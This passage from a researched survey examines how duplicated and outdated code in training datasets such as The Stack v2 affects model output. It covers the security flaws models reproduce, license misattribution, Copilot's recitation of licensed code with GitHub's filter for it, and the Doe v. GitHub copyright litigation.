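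Tests of newer models cover security more broadly. In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) gave 89 programming tasks to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 534 answers, 25.1% had a confirmed vulnerability, with rates of 19.1% for GPT-5.2 and 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Path traversal wasn't among the three most common flaws, so it accounted for at most 14 of the 175 confirmed findings. This share can't be compared with the 95% above, because most of the 89 tasks presumably didn't involve serving files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* describes a test of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini versions by the security company Backslash. All seven wrote insecure code when the prompt didn't mention security, and path traversal was one of the flaws. Repeating the file server test on the models of late 2026 would take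 little effort and would show whether this flaw has become rarer.

### Memorized code or the simplest solution

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from public code, although they can't tell whether the projects or the tutorials had more influence. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't compare the chatbots' answers with any training data, which the companies behind these chatbots don't publish.

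The insecure server is also the simplest one, because a secure server needs the same code plus a check. A model that had learned what each Node.js function does could therefore easily write the insecure version without training on a copy of the snippet.

Repetition could also affect a model's output without verbatim memorization. Suppose 60% of the file servers in a training set lack the check. A model that always chooses the most probable next step might then leave it out every time, even if its code matched no particular file. Removing copies would help only if most of the remaining servers had the check.

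One way to look for memorization is to check for details that a model would be unlikely to produce just because the code is simple. The Bulgarian commission rates that OLMo-3 reproduced were convincing evidence because a model couldn't have worked them out. A file server contains fewer arbitrary choices, but many copies may share an unusual port number or the exact wording of an error message. If chatbots repeated several of these details together, they had probably memorized a copy.

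Researchers could also ask models to write the same server in a programming language with very few public examples. If models omitted the check just as often, repetition of the Node.js snippet probably wouldn't be the cause. The comparison is imperfect because a model can apply patterns learned in one language to another.

An experiment with planted code would provide better evidence. Researchers could invent a library with two equally short functions for opening a file, one safe and one unsafe, and randomly vary how many training examples use each. Neither function would be simpler, so if models trained on more unsafe examples chose the unsafe function more often, the examples would be the cause.

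### Models that repeat old bugs

Other studies come closer to testing memorization by comparing a model's output with a known mistake. Researchers find a bug that programmers later fixed, give a model the code leading up to the bug, and check whether the model writes the flawed version or the corrected one.

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) used bugs from popular Java projects that a programmer could fix by changing one statement. Removing cases where the fix came with other changes left 34,595 bugs. More than half were duplicates, with the same preceding code, mistake and fix, and removing the duplicates left 16,899. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 546 bugs from Defects4J and compared only the first line each model wrote. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities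 in Code?* (Asare and Nagappan, 2022) tested Copilot on vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

| Model | Test cases | Repeated the flaw | Wrote the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Davinci | 16,899 Java bugs | 26% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 16,899 Java bugs | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 546 Java bugs | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 546 Java bugs | 28% | 28% |
| GitHub Copilot | C and C++ vulnerabilities | 33% | 25% |

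The first four rows count only exact matches, except that differences in spacing don't matter in the Codex and CodeGen tests. In the remaining cases, the models usually wrote something else, which could be right or wrong.

These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because every test case is a place where a person made a mistake. A model trained to predict what programmers write may well make the same mistake, even if it never trained on that file. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a programmer had to read data from two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but used `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 did the same. It may have memorized the line, but anyone writing two similar lines in a row could also easily make this mistake.

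The same selection weakens Asare and Nagappan's conclusion that Copilot isn't as bad as human developers. Copilot repeated only a third of the vulnerabilities, but the human error rate in this sample is 100% by design. A fair comparison would also include code that people had written correctly.

Some of the evidence suggests that GPT-4o may have memorized parts of Defects4J, which many researchers have copied and discussed. Guo and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary lines, mostly from the same files as the bugs. GPT-4o reproduced 34% of those lines exactly, but it reproduced either the flawed or the fixed version of 56% of the buggy lines. A match is more likely when either of two answers counts, yet for the other six models the combined rate was lower than the rate for ordinary lines. When GPT-4o wrote a line close to the bug, the line was identical to it 83% of the time. Across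 all seven models the figure was about 40% according to the paper's counts, although its abstract gives 44%.

However, Guo and colleagues found similar patterns for bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have trained on. Memorization of particular files is therefore unlikely to explain all the repeated bugs.

Jesse and colleagues expected Codex to favor the fixes, because programmers had corrected all the bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data. But a fix in the original project doesn't change copies that other people have already made, so Codex could still have trained on the flawed versions. The bugs it repeated had also gone unfixed for longer, a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the correct code. Copilot likewise did worse on older vulnerabilities.

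A long-lived bug has more time to be copied, so these results fit the idea that repetition matters. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the most natural-looking mistakes are hard for people to notice and easy for models to make. Codex gave the bugs and the fixes about the same probability. Counting the public copies of each version would help distinguish the two explanations.

A model that repeats a bug may still be able to write the fix. When Jesse and colleagues inserted a generated comment describing the correct line, Codex wrote 5,149 fixes, up from 2,267 without the comment, although the comment may have given away part of the answer. Even comments generated from the flawed line raised the number of fixes to 3,880. Repeated bugs also rose, from 4,452 to 5,329 with comments describing the correct line and to 6,072 with comments generated from the flawed one.

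### Why deduplication keeps variants of the snippet

Akhoundali and colleagues needed a separate patch for each project because programmers had changed the names and style of the code. Here is another version of the server:

```js
http.createServer(function (request, response) {
  var name = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
  var target = path.join(process.cwd(), name);
  response.end(fs.readFileSync(target));
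}).listen(3000);
```

It has the same flaw as the first version, but exact deduplication would keep both because their hashes differ. Near-deduplication would keep both as well. Each version has 61 tokens and therefore 57 five-token sequences, of which they share 17:

17 / (57 + 57 − 17) = 0.18

A complete file also needs four lines to load the Node.js modules. If those lines were identical in both files, the similarity would rise to 0.38, still far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

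Near-deduplication can remove repaired code, because a five-line patch barely changes a long file and the program may keep only the unpatched copy. Semantic deduplication might group the two versions of the server, but it could also group a secure server with an insecure one and keep either one.

Searching for the flaw itself works better. Akhoundali and colleagues searched for the names of Node.js functions, which stay the same when programmers rename their own variables, and then used static analysis to discard most of the matches. The analysis took about three seconds per file, or roughly 35 hours for all 41,870 files. A dataset developer could spend that long on one flaw, and wouldn't need to confirm it by attacking every server, because wrongly discarding a few thousand safe files would do little harm.

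Removing the insecure examples should make a model's code safer if the model omits the check mainly because there are so many of them. If it does so mainly because the insecure server is simpler, developers would probably gain more by adding examples that include the check.

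## Known vulnerabilities and lost licenses in The Stack v2

Writing a separate search for each of thousands of known flaws, as for the one in the Node.js server, would take a lot of work. An easier method uses corrections that programmers have already made. If anyone has replaced a file with a fixed version in a public project, the old version's hash is enough to find the fix. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) did this for The Stack v2 by matching its files to World of Code, a collection of nearly all public Git repositories. They also used the match to find which project had each file first, and under what license.

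### From a hash to a file's history

The Stack v2 lists the Git hash of every file, so Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't need the files themselves. For each hash, World of Code gives:

1. the commits that added that exact content to a project, with their dates
2. the commits that later replaced it with something else, with their messages
3. the projects that contain those commits, and the projects' licenses

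Suppose a project publishes version A of an image-reading file in 2015, and 200 other projects copy it. In 2018 a programmer in one of them replaces A with version B and writes "fix buffer overflow" in the commit message. BigCode later collects A from a different project that never made the change. That project's history contains no sign of a problem, but A's hash matches the file replaced in the 2018 fix.

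The method depends on exact copies, so a copied file that a programmer edited before committing it appears to begin in that programmer's project.

Jahanshahi and Mockus checked two lists of files, a "full" set of 583 million and a smaller set of 87 million, described as the most heavily deduplicated version. Comparing the two doesn't show the effect of deduplication, for two reasons. First, the smaller set should be part of the full one, but the lists overlapped by only 26%. Second, the full set had probably been near-deduplicated too. The complete collection has over 3 billion files, so the full set is much closer in size to the near-deduplicated training set, for which Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) count 528 million files in the main languages in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*.

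### Newer versions and security fixes

| | Full set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those updates that were bug fixes | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files that nobody changed after creating them | 58% | 53% |

By these figures, about 3% of the files in the full set and 1.5% of those in the smaller set had a bug that someone had already fixed. Half of the updates dated from before mid-2020, more than three years before the September 2023 archive that BigCode used.

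Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that files nobody ever changed are of low quality, because working code seldom starts out free of errors. They say they have no direct evidence for this, and a short, finished file may never need a change.

To find known vulnerabilities, they searched the whole smaller set for updates whose commit messages contained a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalog of security flaws. They found 19,944 files with such an update, about one in 4,400, linked to 6,947 different CVEs.

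The other figures come from samples of one in 128, and the paper suggests multiplying the sample counts by 128. For files with CVE fixes in the smaller set, this gives about 97,000, nearly five times the true count. The sample consisted of commits, and many commits can replace the same widely copied file, so multiplying counts that file repeatedly. Applying the sample's percentages to the number of updated files gives a much closer estimate of about 24,000, so the percentages are more reliable than the scaled-up counts.

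The search for bug fixes is crude because it counts any commit whose message contains a word such as "fix", "error", "problem" or "issue". A message like "add dark mode, closes issue 214" would qualify. Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 of these commits and found three that weren't clearly bug fixes. With so few checked, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 38%. The search also misses fixes that the commit message doesn't mention.

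A CVE number is more specific, but it applies to the whole commit, not to each file in it. In the sample from the full set, 845 commits with CVE numbers had replaced 20,765 of the dataset's files, an average of 25 each. Most security fixes change far fewer files, so some of these commits probably upgraded a whole vendored library, most of whose files had nothing to do with the flaw. The 19,944 files are therefore better described as possibly vulnerable.

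### Orphan vulnerabilities

BigCode collected only the latest revision of each repository's main branch, so most of the outdated files must have come from repositories that were still using them, for example as part of a copied library. In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022), Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus studied orphan vulnerabilities, which are flaws that programmers have fixed in the original but not in the copy.

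They built a tool that starts from a fix, lists the earlier versions of the file, and finds every project whose current code contains one of them. These are the results for three of the four flaws they studied:

| Flaw | Fixed in the original | Projects still vulnerable | Projects with a known fixed version | Projects with an unrecognized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
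| CVE-2021-3449, also in OpenSSL | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |
| CVE-2017-12652, in the image library libpng | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |

Heartbleed was famous, and almost every project that had copied the file had repaired it. Of the 121 that hadn't, 113 had been inactive since before the fix. The libpng flaw got much less attention, and three years after the fix most copies still had it. Reid and colleagues examined ten of the unrecognized libpng versions and found that eight were fixed. If that proportion holds for the other unrecognized versions, about a fifth of all the libpng copies had been repaired.

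Many of these projects are forks. Grouping related repositories reduced the 1,614 vulnerable OpenSSL projects to 132. Ten of those had more than 1,000 stars, so a dataset limited to popular projects could still include the flaw.

Maintainers often don't know that their projects contain vulnerable copied code. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for reporting vulnerable dependencies, flagged none of the libpng copies that Reid and colleagues checked, because it covers only declared dependencies. When the researchers sent a patch to 82 projects, seven accepted it and one upgraded libpng instead. Two decided to keep the vulnerable code, and the rest didn't answer within two weeks.

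A larger study by He and colleagues suggests that such delays are normal. It found 17,314 commits that had copied a file with a vulnerability that was later fixed in the original, and 88% of these copies were part of vendored libraries. The median gap between the original fix and a later change to the copy was 640 days, among cases where both could be dated. Between 47% and 84% of the copies were eventually repaired. The lower figure includes only projects that adopted the exact fixed file, and the upper one includes any later edit, even if it may not have fixed the flaw.

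### Where a file came from and what its license allows

Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 15.5% of files in the full set and 11.3% in the smaller one occur in more than one project. For 67.4% of these files in the full set and 61.8% in the smaller one, The Stack v2 listed a different project from the one where the file first appears in World of Code.

They call these origins misidentified, which is a little harsh, because BigCode recorded where it had obtained each file, and that record can be accurate even if somebody else wrote the code. Who wrote it matters mainly because BigCode also took the license from the project where it found the file. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that GitHub's activity records lacked license information for 97% of repositories. For these, BigCode ran a license detector on files with names such as LICENSE or README, then applied the result to everything in the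 same folder and its subfolders.

BigCode kept files with a permissive license, such as MIT, and files with no license. It excluded restrictive ones such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the GPL as well. The table compares BigCode's licenses with those of the earliest known projects, for the 6.1 million files in the smaller set with a different origin:

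| License in The Stack v2 | License of the earliest known project | Files |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3,269,000 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 1,149,000 |
| Permissive | None | 722,000 |
| None | Permissive | 658,000 |
| None | Restrictive | 193,000 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 93,000 |

The last two rows total about 286,000 files, or 0.3% of the smaller set. The equivalent total for the full set is 2.9 million files, or 0.5%. Most reused files had a different origin, but few of them came from originals with a restrictive license.

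About 4 million files in the smaller set came from projects with no license, 14 times as many as came from restrictively licensed projects. When code has no license, copyright law reserves all rights to the author. BigCode deliberately included unlicensed code and let owners opt out. A developer who wants to avoid this code can't fully rely on the dataset's labels. Keeping only files marked as permissive would remove the 193,000 files in the fifth row, but it would keep the 93,000 in the last row and the 722,000 from unlicensed projects.

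### A file that loses its license

Suppose Ana publishes a project under the GPL in 2012. The license is in a separate file called LICENSE, and one of the project's source files, `sparse.c`, doesn't mention it. In 2016 Ben copies `sparse.c`, unchanged, into a project with an MIT license. Ben's project becomes popular, so BigCode keeps Ben's copy and marks it as permissive. Both copies have the same hash, which can be used to trace the file to Ana's 2012 commit and the GPL, so the file is one of the 93,000.

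If Ana had put a GPL notice at the top of `sparse.c` and Ben had deleted it, Ben's version would have a new hash, its earliest copy in World of Code would be in Ben's project, and the audit would report no conflict. The method therefore finds files that lost their license because it was stored elsewhere, but misses files whose license notice somebody removed. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites research that found license notices changed after copying, both by the original authors, who are allowed to change them, and by people who had copied the code, who probably are not.

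Programmers rarely record where they copied code from. He et al. found a usable reference to the source in only 4.3% of copying events. In one case they confirmed, the GPLv2 repository of the forum software Discourse contains a file under the incompatible Apache 2.0 license, with no record of its origin.

### Errors in licenses and dates

The audit gives each file the license of its earliest known project, but a project can contain code under several licenses. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study which found that, in about half of GitHub projects, the main license didn't reflect all the licenses inside. For example, a file from a GPL project may itself be under the MIT license, and copying that file into an MIT project is fine.

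In a later audit, He and colleagues compared the licenses of projects that shared copied files and found 41,777 possible conflicts. They examined the 326 that involved projects with more than 1,000 stars, reading the license of the copied file itself, and confirmed only 39, or 12%. In 98 cases both projects had copied the same third-party code, and in 43 the copying had gone in the other direction. If 12% of the 286,000 files in the smaller set were real conflicts, there would be about 34,000. This is only an illustration, because He and colleagues selected their cases differently and from popular projects.

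Dates are another source of error. Git takes a commit's date from the computer that creates it, and a user can set that date to anything. World of Code may also be missing the original, which makes the oldest copy it does have look like the source. A more elaborate method by He and colleagues, which also considers each project's age and popularity, was right about 89.5% of 502 origins. Of the 53 errors, 25 involved an original that World of Code didn't have and 11 involved wrong dates. Jahanshahi and Mockus relied on dates alone and report no similar check, so their error rate is unknown and could well be higher.

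### Overlap with GPL projects

In an earlier study, *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap with restrictively licensed code but did not examine who had copied from whom. They collected 35 million files from GitHub projects under the GPL or the similar AGPL, looked for exact copies among 514 million files in six public datasets, and found 38 million. They also searched the comment at the top of each file for the names of these licenses.

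| Dataset | Makers selected code by license | Exact copies of files in GPL or AGPL projects | Files with a GPL or AGPL notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | No | 22.8% | 4.6% |

The two datasets selected by license contain far fewer files with a restrictive notice. But GitHub-Code has the lowest share of exact copies, even though its makers didn't select by license. Choosing repositories by license seems to work well only for files that contain their own license terms.

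The 6.1% for The Stack v1 isn't a rate of infringement, because a GPL project may legally include a file from an MIT project, and that file would count as a match. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such legal copying from infringement. Jahanshahi and Mockus took the direction of copying into account for The Stack v2 and found a share of 0.5% or less. The two studies differ in other ways too, but permissive code that GPL projects had borrowed probably accounts for much of the gap.

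The search also found 11 million opening comments that restricted copying but named none of these licenses. One file in RedPajama was marked proprietary and confidential and prohibited reproduction without consent.

All of these audits compare whole files, so they miss a licensed function pasted into a new file. Golubev, Povarov and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Potential Code Borrowing and License Violations in Java Projects*, looked for copied methods in the same projects that Golubev and Bryksin later used to study cloning. They dated each method by the day most of its lines were last changed, and treated the older of two matching methods as the possible source. They assigned each method the license in its file's header, or the project's license if the header had none.

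Of the methods long enough to compare, 9.4% might violate a license. For 4%, every older match had a license that prohibited the copying. For the other 5.4%, only some did, so the programmer could have copied from a source that allowed it. Many of the possible violations involved projects with no license.

For most pairs of common licenses, Golubev and colleagues found about as much apparent copying in one direction as in the other, and they suggest that developers pay little attention to licenses. The same symmetry would appear if the dates often gave the wrong direction of copying. When a programmer reformats an old method, it gets a new date, so a copy can look older than the original.

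### Choosing which copy to keep

Near-deduplication makes it important to choose the right copy, because the others disappear. Suppose a duplicate cluster contains three versions of a file with 1,000 tokens of code:

| Version | Stars | GPL notice | Security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Fixed original, in a fork | 40 | Yes | No |

If the notice has 120 tokens and the fix adds 50 in one place, the similarities between the versions range from 0.85 to 0.95, well above the 0.7 threshold. BigCode prefers files from repositories with more stars and forks, so it would keep the copy, which has the flaw and lacks the notice.

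A rule based on history would use the newest version as the best guide to what the code should contain and the oldest as the best guide to its owner and license. Here the developer would take the fixed code, label it GPL and leave it out under BigCode's policy.

Real version histories are more complicated. In the full set, files with a newer version had an average of 1.9 newer versions, often because different projects had changed the same file in different ways. The most recent version might come from a project that added a feature but never applied the fix. A newer version can also introduce bugs or have a different license. If several outdated files lead to the same corrected one, replacing them all creates exact duplicates, so developers should replace files before deduplicating.

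Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't train a model, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether correcting the data would make a model's code safer. The effect might be small, because the 19,944 files are a tiny part of the smaller set and most of them probably have few close copies left after near-deduplication. However, BigCode made about five passes over the data when it trained its two smaller StarCoder2 models, so those models would have seen even a file with no copies several times.

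Researchers could measure the effect by training two models on the smaller set, one with the original files and one with the fixed versions, and then giving both models the code that comes just before each fix. If the first model wrote the flawed lines more often, the outdated files would be the cause.

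## GitHub Copilot and the repetition of licensed code

A wrong license label in a dataset matters most when a model reproduces the mislabeled code in someone else's program. The best-documented examples come from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

### 41 recitations in 453,780 suggestions

Nearly 300 employees tried Copilot during its early development. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions from this trial to find out how often they repeated training code.

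A program first picked out suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data. Names and punctuation marks each counted as a word, while spaces and line breaks didn't count. An average line has ten such words, so a match had to be about six lines long, including anything the programmer had already typed. GitHub's developers then sorted the matches by hand.

| Stage | Suggestions left | Share of all suggestions |
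|---|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 | 100% |
| At least 60 words in common with training code | 473 | 0.10% |
| After removing near-repeats of other matches | 185 | 0.04% |
| After removing generic code | 41 | 0.009% |

The generic code included lists of prime numbers, long repetitive sequences and standard ways of using a popular library. GitHub called the remaining 41 suggestions recitations. On average, an employee received about one for every ten weeks of using Copilot for Python.

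LibrePlanet's *Group*, a wiki page about Copilot, attributes a figure of 0.1% to GitHub's website. The 473 matches give about the same rate, but most of them were repeats or generic code. The lowest figure, 0.009%, slightly understates what users saw because it counts a recitation once even if Copilot offered it again a moment later. GitHub estimates that 17% of the matches would be recitations if repeats were included, which is about 80 suggestions, or 0.018%. None of these rates includes copies with a name changed every few lines, and GitHub acknowledges that its program had trouble detecting some suggestions with an obvious source.

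Each of the 41 recited passages occurred in at least 10 training files, and 35 occurred in more than 100. The most common was the text of the GPL, which Copilot had trained on more than 700,000 times and suggested as the start of an empty file. Another passage came from robotics coursework. Several variations of it were on GitHub, so exact deduplication would have kept them all. The study counted files rather than repositories, and one repository can contain several copies.

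Repetition is the obvious explanation for these results, since Copilot trained on each file only once. But GitHub counted copies only for passages that Copilot had produced, so, as with CodeParrot, the counts can't be used to estimate how likely a passage with 10 or 100 copies is to appear. With only 41 cases, passages from fewer than 10 files could make up as much as 7% of all recitations.

Most recitations came at the beginning of a file, where Copilot had little context. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file had some content before suggesting anything, which should reduce recitation without removing any copies from the training data.

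The study is now of historical interest because it covers one programming language and a model from 2021. Its low rate of repetition is also a poor guide to how much agents repeat when they write whole projects, since some agents in *E2E-SWE* repeated much of a public repository.

### The square root function from Quake III

In 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to write out a function from the video game Quake III Arena that quickly estimates 1/√*x*. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025), which adapts Ronacher's test for newer models, notes that the function is well known for the constant 0x5F3759DF. Mathematicians have since found constants that work slightly better, so a model that calculated its own constant would be unlikely to choose this one.

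DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, reports that Copilot reproduced the function verbatim and argues that the GPL applies to the output. DeVault, who founded a company that competes with GitHub, also says that Ronacher used a deliberately suggestive prompt that included the first letters of the function's name. The test therefore shows that Copilot had memorized the function, but not how often a programmer would get it by accident.

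Programmers had copied the method long before they could copy it from the game's published source. The version that Lomont, in *Fast Inverse Square Root*, found on a programming forum was already in several online libraries by 2003. id Software released the Quake III source under the GPL in 2005. The two versions use the same constant but different names:

```c
/* Version from the forum */
float xhalf = 0.5f * x;
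i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);

/* Quake III */
x2 = number * 0.5F;
i  = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
```

Libraries that contained the method before 2005 can't have taken it from the GPL release, so some versions probably had other licenses or none. Neither Lomont nor DeVault counted the copies. A count would have to separate copies of the Quake III text, which the GPL covers, from independently written versions of the same method.

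Copilot also added a license comment that named V. Petkov as the author and had weaker terms than the GPL. According to DeVault, Petkov didn't write the function. Copilot may have memorized a relabeled copy, or it may have joined the function to an unrelated license header, since CodeParrot often wrote a new header after finishing a function. In either case, a license comment written by a model isn't reliable evidence of the code's actual license.

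### Tim Davis's sparse matrix code

Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, reported in 2022 that Copilot was producing large parts of his code without its license. According to DevClass, Davis typed the comment "sparse matrix transpose" in a C++ file, and Copilot's first suggestion closely matched his published code, including the comments. LibrePlanet's page gives the length of the copied code as 16 to 22 lines.

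A member of GitHub's Copilot team suggested that Copilot might have taken the code from other files open on Davis's computer. Davis replied that the code wasn't on that computer, and another programmer got similar results. The team member also suggested that the same code, or something very similar, might appear many times in public repositories.

That is plausible, although no reliable count of the copies is available. The original is part of SuiteSparse, a collection of programs for matrices that are mostly zeros. Davis's header in the current file, *cs_transpose.c*, gives the license as LGPL 2.1 or later, which allows reuse under certain conditions. Debian, a version of Linux that distributes the collection, lists three duplicates of this 28-line file. But Debian contains only a small part of all public code, so the total could be much higher.

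The license labels on those copies may also be wrong. The programs in the collection have a variety of licenses, according to SageMath's *suitesparse*, so a project that includes the whole collection may display a license that applies to only some of it.

Davis had also turned on the setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Alex Graveley, Copilot's inventor, replied that the suggested code was "similar, but different" from the original. The differences may explain why the filter didn't block it, but they don't rule out memorization. The matching comments are good evidence that Copilot had trained on some version of the file, because a programmer solving the same problem independently would probably have written different ones.

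### What the filter compares

GitHub introduced the filter in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. In 2023 GitHub added code referencing, which lets users allow such suggestions and see where the matching code appears.

Both compare the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public repositories on GitHub.com. A short suggestion can therefore match because of code the programmer has already written.

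GitHub's FAQ at the time of Davis's report said that the filter also caught near matches, but the passage that DevClass quotes doesn't define them. If a match requires 150 identical characters, small edits are enough to avoid one:

| Change to a copied passage | Would it still match? |
|---|---|
| New indentation or line breaks | Yes |
| A new name for a variable used every few lines | Probably not |
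| A new comment every few lines | Probably not |
| Different code with the same behavior | No |

Suppose someone changes four evenly spaced characters in a function with 600 non-whitespace characters. The longest unchanged stretch is then about 120 characters, too short for a match. If the function has 200 tokens and the edits fall in four well-separated ones, the two versions still share 176 of the 196 five-token sequences in each, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.81. Near-deduplication at the usual threshold of 0.7 would treat files containing only these versions as duplicates, but the filter might find no match. The filter would also miss functional memorization, such as OLMo-3's rewritten table of Bulgarian commission rates.

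The filter can also miss exact copies. According to GitHub's documentation, the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. A model may have trained on a repository that its owner deleted before the latest refresh. If the code in it was widely copied, the filter can still find it in another repository.

When Copilot suggests code as someone types, code referencing checks the suggestion only after the programmer accepts it, and doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered. In Copilot Chat, the references come with the response.

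Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, can't block matches. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), it marks them in its session log even if the user has chosen to block them, so the user has to read the log before using the code. This could matter more as agents write more new files, since earlier versions of Copilot produced most of their matches in empty or nearly empty files.

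GitHub's documentation puts the rate of matches at under 1% of suggestions, compared with 0.1% in the 2021 study. The difference doesn't show that copying increased, because the filter usually needs fewer characters for a match than the study did, and GitHub's figure isn't limited to Python. For an employee in the 2021 trial, who received about 1,150 Python suggestions a week, a rate of 1% would have meant 11 or 12 matches a week instead of about one.

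### Why one passage returns several licenses

While developing code referencing, GitHub (2023) found that when a suggestion matches public code, the matching passage often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories. These repositories frequently have different licenses, some of which conflict.

Code referencing shows the license of the repository, which may differ from the license of the passage, as in The Stack v2. Suppose 200 repositories contain a function that its author released under the LGPL. If 40 kept the LGPL, 100 use the MIT license and 60 have no license, half of the results will show MIT, and a programmer who goes by the most common label will follow the wrong license.

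Several people may also have written the same code independently. GitHub's instructions for testing the feature ask users to start a function called `fizzBuzz`. This is a common exercise in which a program counts upward and replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. One sample log lists a match in a GPL repository and another in a repository with no identified license. A second log lists an MIT repository and one whose license is unknown. The GPL repository's author probably has no claim over other people's solutions to such a simple exercise, but a reader can't tell that from the first log.

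GitHub's 2022 preview used a shorter example, a line that starts many programs built with the web framework React:

```js
const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))
```

The line appears in thousands of files under many licenses because it is the conventional way to start such a program. At 65 characters, it is also too short to trigger the filter on its own.

GitHub promised in that preview that users would be able to sort matches by license and commit date. The sample logs in its current documentation show a license and web address for each match, and sometimes an extract, but never the date of the matching code. Dates would help a programmer rule out many of the later copies, though they wouldn't establish where the code originated.

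Conflicting license labels also affect GitHub's promise to cover certain legal claims against its business customers. When it announced the general release, GitHub extended this protection to customers who use code referencing and comply with the cited licenses, but it didn't explain what they should do if those licenses conflict. A cautious customer could rewrite the passage or use a library whose license is clear.

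Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to measure licensed output, because they must first establish which license is correct for a widely copied function. LiCoEval, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether models comply with licenses when they generate code. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the likely origin and license of generated code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes how to handle near-identical snippets under different licenses as an open research problem.

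A fair test would use functions that have a well-documented origin and are distinctive enough that a model would be unlikely to write them independently. It would measure separately how often a model reproduces these functions and how often it names the right license. Comparing functions with few copies against functions with many would show whether duplication makes a model less likely to name the right license as well as more likely to reproduce the code.

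### The claims in Doe v. GitHub

In 2022 a group of anonymous software developers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the use of their code to train Codex and Copilot. They proposed a class action, which would also represent other developers in the same position.

One of the developers' main claims relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice and the terms of a license. Section 1202(b) prohibits people from removing this information without permission, or distributing copies from which someone has removed it, if they know or have reason to know that doing so will help copyright infringement. The developers also claim breach of contract, arguing that the companies broke the terms of open-source licenses.

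Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* reports that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023, including those for fraud and interference with a contract. In June 2024 he dismissed the claims about removed copyright information for the second time, but the contract claims remained. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), he ruled that the law covers only identical copies and that the developers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced an identical copy of any of their works.

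Tigar allowed the developers to appeal the DMCA question before the rest of the case was over, as Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard arguments on February 11, 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* still listed the opinion as pending in late May 2026. If the developers win, their DMCA claims can go ahead, but they will still have to prove them.

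### Must a copy be identical?

The developers' supporters object that the law's wording doesn't require identical copies. STM, an association of academic publishers, argued in a brief with the Authors Guild and other groups that requiring identical copies also conflicts with the law's purpose and with international copyright treaties. The groups warned that text is especially easy to alter. If only identical copies counted, someone could delete a copyright notice, rename one variable and claim that the result was no longer a copy.

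One argument for the requirement is that a programmer who writes a new function resembling an old one hasn't removed the old copyright notice, because the new function never had it. A looser rule could also turn many disputes about similar code into DMCA claims. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the technology industry groups Chamber of Progress and CCIA ask the court to uphold Tigar's decision.

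The objection about renaming is strong when someone deliberately disguises a complete file. It is harder to apply to a model, which may produce similar code because it memorized a file or because the task has few sensible solutions. A rule that covered close copies would need to separate these cases, for example by checking for matching comments or arbitrary values. By that standard, Davis's example would be much better evidence of memorization than a FizzBuzz function.

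Copilot's suggestion of Davis's code would probably not meet a strict identicality requirement, because a GitHub engineer called it different from the original. The Quake III function is more likely to meet it, since Copilot reproduced it verbatim. But Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, describes the requirement as a comparison with the original work. If that work is the whole game, one function isn't an identical copy of it, so the court's definition of "work" could matter as much as its definition of "identical".

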